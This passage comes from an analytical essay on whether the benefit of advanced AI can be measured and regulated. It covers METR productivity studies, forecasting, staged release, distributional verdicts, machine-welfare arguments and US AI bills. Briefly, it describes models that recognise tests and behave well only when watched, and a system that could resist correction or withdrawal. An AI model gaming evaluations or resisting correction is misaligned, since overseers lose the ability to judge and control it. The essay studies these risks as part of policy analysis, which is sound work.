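The developers could usually predict which tasks would take longer, and misjudged only the AI's effect on their speed. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said the work took less effort with AI, which might be why it seemed quicker, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that reduced effort explained the delay.

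The trial was small, and its programmers knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from AI. Beginners, or people starting a new project, might have gained a lot. The tools have also become much better since early 2025. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

METR tried to repeat the measurement with better tools, starting in August 2025. 57 programmers did more than 800 tasks. Those who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both results were also consistent with no effect. METR (2026) thinks the real gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did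 not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, which would have shown a large benefit.

Measuring the counterfactual benefit of AI requires some people to go without it. Those people become harder to find as more people depend on AI, which makes it harder to learn the value of AI by using it.

METR has also tried other methods. In one, an AI judge read records of seven staff members' work and estimated that it would have taken them about 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI, according to METR (2026). METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median worker said that AI made them three times as fast, but that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. Both answers can be right. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive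 chart in an hour instead of a week, but they would never have bothered to build it without AI.

The survey's figures may still be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who said on at least two measures that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could see the finished work of two, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

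In a November 2026 pilot study, METR compared an older AI model with a newer one, so nobody had to work without AI. Participants were randomly given one of the models and had eight hours to make a program run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This shows that the newer model was about 1.8 times as helpful on that task, but not how much either model helped compared with no AI.

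The answer also depends on what researchers count. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study of software developers in which AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. Developers put more programs into app stores, but downloads did not rise to match. Downloads are a better indication than coding activity of whether people are better off.

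If experienced professionals can use a tool for months and be wrong about whether it saves them time, users' reports on whether a new intelligence is good for us are weaker evidence than they seem. This matters most when the benefit is modest, because a large one, such as the disappearance of a disease, would be obvious without a careful trial.

### What tests show about aims

Testers study a system's aims by putting it in situations where it could gain by misbehaving and watching what it does. Recent models often identify such a situation as a likely test, which makes their good behaviour weaker evidence of their aims.

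Suppose developers think a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a dangerous one would misbehave in 90% of tests if it believed the situations were real. If the system passes a test, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 50% to 9%. But if a dangerous system recognises four out of five tests as tests and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 18% of them all, and a pass lowers the chance only to 45%. More tests of the same kind would help little if the system could recognise them all in the same way.

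Outside testers also have limited time and access. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days to test what it could do, and used five tasks. METR was studying whether the model would speed up AI research, and did not try to assess the model's aims. It had much better access for a later study of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

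### Foreseeing the effects on society

In the early 1900s, a British royal commission on motor cars thought dust from untarred roads was one of the worst problems cars caused. It did not foresee suburbs where nobody could buy food without driving, and people understood that problem only after they had built the suburbs.

David Collingridge described the general difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. People do eventually learn what a technology does, but only after they have built their jobs, laws and habits around it.

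Reliance on AI could also become harder to reverse over time. A hospital that replaces its junior doctors with a machine can cancel the contract in the first year, but after twenty years it may have no senior doctors left to train new ones.

People's expectations are an unreliable substitute for observing what AI does. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,000 American workers between late 2024 and early 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20%. Those who used AI at work put it at 25%, and the more hours they used it, the more worried they were. Yet the researchers found no statistically significant change in job advertisements or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI, though some other studies have found losses among young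 workers.

The workers could still be right, because the two years are not yet over. People are usually quite good at judging this sort of risk. In 2024 American workers thought they had a 13% chance of losing their job for any reason over the next year, and the actual rate was about 16%. Programmers who use AI every day may learn what it can do, but that experience can't show them how their employers will respond.

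### Releasing a system in stages

One response to Collingridge's dilemma is to release a system gradually, so that people can learn its effects while they can still change it. In 2019 OpenAI released a language model called GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, because it feared people would use the largest to produce fake news. It released the largest after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. A company can also begin with a few hundred testers, or with one country, and expand only if nothing goes wrong.

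A trial with a few hundred users works well for finding common problems that show up quickly. If a medical adviser misreads one prescription in fifty, those users will discover it within days.

Rare disasters are harder to detect. Suppose 10,000 people use a system for a year without a serious accident. The yearly risk could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 for each user, because at that risk there would be a 5% chance of seeing no accidents. At the same rate, a billion users would have about 300,000 serious accidents a year.

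Some effects do not occur on a small scale. If a machine takes the work of one town's accountants, they can move to another town, but moving does not help if every town has the machine. Other effects are too slow to test for before release, since no company will wait twenty years to find out whether students have stopped learning chemistry.

A staged release must also be reversible. OpenAI could have stopped after releasing the first version of GPT-2, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. A system capable of resisting correction might behave well through every early stage, but its behaviour would not really matter until the last one.

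Staged release also starts too late for some dangers. Anthropic's models already help build their successors before being released to the public, and OpenAI's agents caused trouble during training and testing. For a system that can do research or attack computers, the first stage begins when its developers switch it on.

### The record of forecasts

If tests cannot show what a new intelligence will do to society, forecasts may not help either, because no forecaster has a track record on the subject. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecast of AGI's arrival has yet come due. People already disagree about whether AGI exists, so even its arrival might not settle whose forecast was right.

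Past predictions of when AI would reach human level give little reason for confidence in new ones. An analysis of 95 of them found that experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts, as well as earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasts have also changed a great deal. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that could outperform people at every task was 2060. A year later it was 2047, but researchers who were asked instead about the full automation of labour, which sounds similar, gave a median date of 2116.

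One recent forecast has nearly been tested. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. About a year later, AI helped to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. If this counts as AI solving the problem, it favours the first group by 81 to 30, or 2.7 to 1. This is mild evidence, and being right about mathematics does not show that someone will be right about wages.

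Forecasters still give distant dates for broader abilities. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other questions) in 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). These dates are hard to reconcile with AI companies' forecasts, though "every occupation" is a demanding standard. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results.

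All these forecasts are about when a new intelligence will arrive, and two people who agree that it will come in 2035 can disagree completely about whether it will do any good. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the outcome would change under a different policy. They also suggest that governments should prepare for several possible futures, as armies do, and decide in advance which events would make them change their plans. One of their examples is AI that can complete a software project of several weeks by itself. (Language models drafted most of the RAND review, and people directed and checked the work.)

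### Writing down what could go wrong

Insurers have some practice at pricing disasters that have never happened. The US government requires them to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that scatters radioactive material over part of Atlanta. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating losses from hypothetical AI disasters in the same way.

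They suggest dividing the work between two groups. One writes detailed stories about how an AI system could cause a catastrophe, including what might have prevented it. The other, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how likely each story is and how much damage it would do. The groups then repeat the process, so that events move from the unimagined to the imagined before anybody has to live through them. In the simplest version of the model, the total loss over a period of t years is

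X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that period and each Z is the damage from one of them. If a certain kind of catastrophe happens on average once in fifty years and costs $20 billion, the average loss is $400 million a year. An insurer that looked only at past losses would put it at zero until the first one happened.

Carpenter and colleagues want the two groups to be independent, which seems wise. People tend to find a vivid story more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. An underwriter who did not write the story has less reason to be attached to it. The exercise can also calm people, because some fears look much less probable once somebody has to explain each step.

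The approach helps with unawareness but cannot remove it, since both groups can consider only what a person or an AI assistant can think of. Even professionals' probabilities would be guesses. A list of catastrophes also leaves out the benefits. To judge whether a new intelligence was worth having, somebody would need to write equally detailed stories about its benefits and have equally sceptical people estimate their probabilities.

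### Why drug approval is hard to copy

Since 1962, American law has required companies to show that a new drug works, not just that it is safe, before they can sell it. Under the same standard, developers of a new intelligence would have to show that it benefits people before releasing it.

Drug trials are possible partly because doctors know what to look for. A new drug might damage the liver, but Carpenter and colleagues note that doctors already know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and how it affects the patient. They only have to find out how often the drug causes it. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems needed to count such harms. AI has nothing similar yet, though researchers could presumably develop some of it.

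Other features of a drug trial have no real counterpart for a general-purpose mind:

| What a drug trial relies on | The difficulty with a general-purpose mind |
| --- | --- |
| A stated use, such as treating psoriasis | People can use it for almost anything, including things nobody tested |
| A fixed product and dose | Developers update it, and users give it new tools or run more copies |
| A similar group of patients who go without | There is no second society to compare with ours |
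| Volunteers who bear most of the risk | An accident could harm people who never agreed to take part |
| A substance that cannot recognise a trial | The system may behave differently when it suspects a test |

Even with these advantages, drug approval can miss serious harms. The painkiller Vioxx passed its trials and was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. A human-level intelligence might be harder to withdraw than a drug, because it could resist.

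Regulators could still borrow part of the method by approving specific uses of an AI system instead of the system as a whole. They could require a company to show in a randomised trial that its system reads chest scans as well as a radiologist, or that pupils who use its tutor learn more than pupils who don't. This would give patients and schools much better evidence than a benchmark score. It would work best for the narrow tools that Aguirre prefers, because a general-purpose mind could pass the scan-reading trial and still be able to design a poison.

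## Who counts as humanity, and who judges the benefit

Even if regulators could foresee everything a new intelligence would do to every person on Earth, they could disagree about whether it would benefit humanity. Some people would gain and others would lose, and regulators cannot learn from a trial how much one person's loss matters compared with another's gain.

### One economy, several verdicts

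Imagine a country of five people in which a company introduces an AI system. The system takes over much of the work of the shop assistant, the clerk and the accountant, so their pay falls. The farmer gets better forecasts and a bigger harvest.

| Person | Income before | Income after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farmer | $10,000 | $12,000 | +20% |
| Shop assistant | $20,000 | $16,000 | −20% |
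| Clerk | $30,000 | $24,000 | −20% |
| Accountant | $40,000 | $32,000 | −20% |
| Owner of the AI company | $100,000 | $216,000 | +116% |
| Total | $200,000 | $300,000 | +50% |

The system is a great benefit if we judge by total income, but not if we judge by the median person, the clerk, who loses a fifth of her income. Anyone who judges by the worst-off person, roughly as the philosopher John Rawls recommended for a society's basic institutions, will approve of the system because the farmer gains. The system would probably lose a referendum by three votes to two.

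The owner gains $116,000 and three people lose a total of $18,000, so he could repay them in full and still be $98,000 better off. Some economists count a change as an improvement whenever the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. That is a reasonable test of whether the country has become richer, but the clerk is still worse off unless the owner repays her.

Adding up dollars also assumes that an extra $1,000 is worth as much to the owner as to the clerk. We can drop that assumption by using θ, Growiec and Prettner's measure of how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If θ is 1, so that every doubling of income is worth the same, the change is about as good as a 6% rise in everyone's income. If θ is 1.5, the value they prefer, it is about as bad as a 1.4% cut in everyone's income. Two economists could therefore agree on every dollar figure in the table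 and still disagree about whether the company should have built the system.

Income is only part of what people would gain or lose. If the system also cured dementia and everyone could afford the cure, the clerk might happily accept lower pay. Most of Amodei's forecasts concern health, and a cheap treatment can reach almost everybody. People's interests also differ by age and health, since the old and the ill have more to gain from developing the system quickly.

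### The share that goes to employees

There is already some evidence about who gains as the American economy grows. In *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026), the International Business Times reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half in records going back to 1929. The figure is lower than the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite, partly because it excludes what self-employed people earn from their own work.

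We would expect employees' share of income to fall if machines were replacing workers, but a fall is weak evidence that they are. In America, that share had been falling gradually for decades before ChatGPT, and economists have also blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of very large firms. Building data centres may lower the share too, because gross income includes the money that covers equipment's loss of value. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so buying them increases that part of income without making anyone richer.

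Employees' total pay can also rise while their share of income falls. If their share slipped from 51% to 49.6% while total income grew by 5%, their pay would still rise by about 2%. The share also doesn't show how pay is distributed among employees, so we can't use it to determine whether the clerk is losing.

Nobody has a reliable forecast of what comes next. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not say which of its three futures is most likely. It also describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 200 economists, executives and researchers asked policymakers to prepare for a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution". The signatories included Daron Acemoglu, whose 2024 estimate of AI's effect on productivity was among the lowest.

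### What people say they want

Surveys can show what people hope for and whom they would trust to decide, but not which way of judging benefit is right. Anthropic (2026) commissioned one of the largest, the Anthropic Public Record, for which the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025.

Respondents chose their three main hopes for AI from a list of 17. Nearly half (48%) chose curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's, and 36% chose helping people with disabilities. Therapy and relief from loneliness came near the bottom. The two most common fears were job loss (64%) and people losing the ability to think for themselves (56%). More people worried about criminals or terrorists using AI than about AI "going rogue". Respondents could pick only three hopes but as many of the 20 fears as they liked, so the higher percentages for fears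 don't mean that fear outweighs hope.

The wish for cures gives the optimists some support, but the survey asked about AI in general. Someone who wants a treatment for Alzheimer's may not care whether it comes from an independent mind or from a tool like AlphaFold.

People who used AI at work every day were less worried about job loss (54%) than people who did not use it at all (70%). But Hartley and colleagues found that workers who used AI thought they were more likely than average to lose their jobs to it. Both findings may be right, because the first question was about a general worry and the second was about a person's own job over the next two years.

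Among people who feared becoming dependent on AI, about a fifth said that losing it tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who did not fear dependence. Regular users may have learned that there is little to fear, or people may stop worrying about dependence as they become dependent. In the second case, their later approval would be weak evidence that AI was good for them.

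Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate public distrust of companies like itself. It had a greater stake in the finding that 71% want government to play a part in developing and regulating AI, since it has itself proposed new government powers.

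Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews with users of its AI system, Claude, in 159 countries. An entrepreneur in Nigeria with no savings hoped that AI might help them stop living hand to mouth. An American technical support specialist lost a job because the employer wanted to use AI instead. These two resemble the farmer and the clerk, but people who use Claude and agree to an interview are not a representative sample of humanity.

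The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI's *AI Index Report 2026* compiles surveys from many countries. In one, the polling company Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. Of these, 59% said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said the products made them nervous. In the United States, 67% expected AI to eliminate jobs, while more than 60% of people in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico and India expected it to create more jobs than it eliminated. Americans' wishes are therefore a poor guide to those of humanity as a whole.

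The wording of a question matters too. Google, which also develops AI, and Ipsos asked people whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or to protect industries through regulation. Worldwide, 58% chose science and 41% chose regulation. The result might have been quite different if the second option had been protecting people from accidents.

Experts and the public also expect different things. Pew Research Center (2025), a non-profit, put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. These are the shares who expected AI to have a positive effect over the next twenty years:

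| Area | AI experts | US adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

The experts had all written papers or given talks for AI conferences. They know more about the technology than most people, but they also tend to earn their living from it. The two groups agreed that government oversight might be too lax.

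A newer survey, also done for Anthropic, suggests that some of the disagreement comes from different expectations of what AI will be able to do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. It found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

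Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and about equally so. The two groups therefore seem to have similar ideas about what capable machines would do to jobs, and to disagree mainly about how capable the machines will be. According to a Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), Anthropic's economic model predicts American growth of 17.1% in 2030 from the median staff member's answers, and 5.4% from the median adult's. Both are far above the usual 2%, but clerks can still end up worse off in an economy that grows by 17%.

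### Whether the machines' own welfare may count

All these verdicts are based only on the welfare of human beings. If the new minds were conscious and their welfare counted too, someone judging by the total might favour the machines, just as someone judging by the total in the example would favour the owner.

Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on the AGI definition described earlier, thinks this way of reasoning is dangerous. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he criticizes total utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much total wellbeing as possible across all beings that can feel, without favoring our own species. He says this view is much more common in AI companies than among the public.

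Suppose the energy and materials that keep one woman comfortable could instead run a thousand conscious programs, each as happy as she is. If we measure benefit by total happiness, moving those resources to the programs would be a gain of 999 happy lives. The same calculation applies to everyone else, so the total is highest when no humans are left. Philosophers call a being that turns resources into happiness this efficiently a utility monster, and usually mention it as an objection to utilitarianism.

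The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom use a kinder name, "super-beneficiary". In a passage that Hendrycks quotes from *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, they write that total wellbeing would be "much greater" in a world of such beings than with "life as we know it". They also describe a compromise in which humans keep 0.01% of all resources and the machines get the rest.

Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium, which understates its size if civilisation spreads into space. If we could reach a billion times Earth's resources, a 0.01% share would be worth 100,000 Earths. His better objection is that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. Someone who cares only about total happiness might risk human extinction to preserve the chance of creating a vast number of happy machines, even if they would prefer that humans survive too. Hendrycks imagines the public voting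 to limit AI's power, and people inside a company releasing a system they consider wiser than the voters.

Some prominent people have said they would accept AI replacing humanity. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that the computer scientist Richard Sutton has said AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that some people in the industry want this to happen and see it as the next step in evolution (openparliament.ca).

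It is much less clear how common such views are. Hendrycks cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive. These are Critch's own estimates, not survey results. Much of Hendrycks's other evidence is about who has lived with, married or hired whom, which shows little about what any of these people would do.

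People on the side he criticises replied in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter would like to see a conscious, flourishing superintelligence, but says this is a poor reason to build one now, because a misaligned system would not aim at anybody's wellbeing, even other machines'. The commenter adds that "surely there is a way to do this without also wiping out humanity". Another says a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AI might feel nothing or mostly suffer.

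Commenters also question whether the theory's unwelcome conclusion proves it wrong, as Hendrycks argues. Impartiality would have required slave owners to free their slaves, and they would have found that unwelcome too. Hendrycks prefers a theory he calls Eigenism, in which people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. According to one commenter, the paper that sets it out gives a family dog about three-quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. If so, that is a strange result for a theory meant to match common sense.

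Hendrycks's critics seem right that machine suffering and happiness could matter, and he seems right that nobody should gamble with human survival to benefit machines. These positions are compatible. Most people value all patients' lives equally, yet think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. We can likewise give weight to a machine's welfare without allowing anyone to sacrifice human lives for it.

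A machine's happiness is not a benefit to humanity. Developers who count it as a reason to build a new mind should say so, because most people will assume that a promise to benefit humanity is about them.

### What OpenAI's mission requires

The best-known promise of that sort is OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is a legal commitment as well as a slogan. The OpenAI Foundation's mission statement does not specify whether this means that total income rises or that everyone gains. In the country of five people, total income rose, but not all five people gained.

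When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it put its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The non-profit Foundation appoints the directors and can remove them. Delaware law, under which the company is incorporated, lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue the directors for neglecting this balance, so a clerk who loses her job to the company's product cannot sue them on those grounds.

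Even if a shareholder sued, the court would not have to decide whether humanity had benefited. Delaware law protects the directors' decision if they were informed, had no personal interest in it and reached a balance that a person of sound judgement could approve. Directors could pass that test even if most people became poorer.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, had more power to insist on terms. They agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI accepted several conditions. Under these conditions, the directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' profits on safety and security issues, and a committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model. These powers are useful for dealing with danger and control, but the published conditions set no measure of how much good AGI should do, or for whom.

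The Foundation does pursue benefits directly. Its recent projects include AI forecasting for smallholder farmers, some of whom are among the poorest people in the world. This work could do a lot of good, but its effects could still be small compared with the effects of AGI on everyone's wages, so it cannot show that the mission has succeeded.

### Powers to approve and to block

Members of Congress have proposed letting the government make some of these decisions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals under consideration in early December 2026. None of them is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

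| Proposal | Who tests the models | Power to stop a model | Other features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block one that seems unacceptably dangerous | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability when models act against third parties in unintended ways |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval | A full licensing system |
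| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into companies' internal work, because it covers models that a developer uses only internally. That matters if the danger begins when a system starts helping to build its successor. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. The exception is an emergency power, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

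Nothing in these descriptions suggests that a developer would have to show that its model does any good. The Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, Celeste Maloy, wants companies to show "they've done their homework" before wide release, by which she means work on safety. Other proposals from 2026 are also about limiting harm:

- In July, a bill announced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) would have required developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems.
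- The original FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, asked for independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- In September, Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported. Their draft would have overridden state laws.

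Adam Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, says in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that AI "undoubtedly holds great opportunity for scientific advancement". But he treats the opportunity as given and asks Congress to deal with the threats.

Suppose that two models each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious accident, and that one designs vaccines while the other writes advertisements. Under a rule based only on danger, officials would have to approve both or block both. Drug regulators, by contrast, weigh benefits against harms. They allow chemotherapy that makes patients very ill because it may save their lives, but they would never allow the same side effects in a headache pill. An official deciding whether a model is "unacceptably" dangerous might quietly weigh its benefits too, but it would be better to do this openly.

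One reason not to require proof of benefit is that nobody could supply it in advance for a general-purpose mind, so a strict requirement would amount to a ban. Another is that officials might favor their friends' models when judging which are beneficial. For most products, we let buyers judge whether they are worth having. That works well for a toaster, which mainly affects its buyer, but a person buying an AI system has little reason to consider the risk it poses to everyone else.

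Liability partly solves this problem. If a developer has to pay for the harm its system does, it has a reason to release the system only when it expects to earn more than the damage will cost. This is an indirect test of benefit, and it may be popular. In Anthropic's survey, 47% of Americans put holding companies liable for harm among their top three ways to ensure that AI benefits humanity, more than chose any other answer.

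But the test measures benefits by what customers will pay, so a cure for baldness could easily count for more than a cure for malaria. It also fails for the largest disasters, because a bankrupt company cannot pay damages and the disaster may kill the relatives who would have sued.

Americans are also only about 4% of humanity. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, according to Stanford HAI. If an American official approved a new intelligence, a farmer in Malawi would have to live with the result, though she can't vote in American elections and probably owns no shares in the company that built it.
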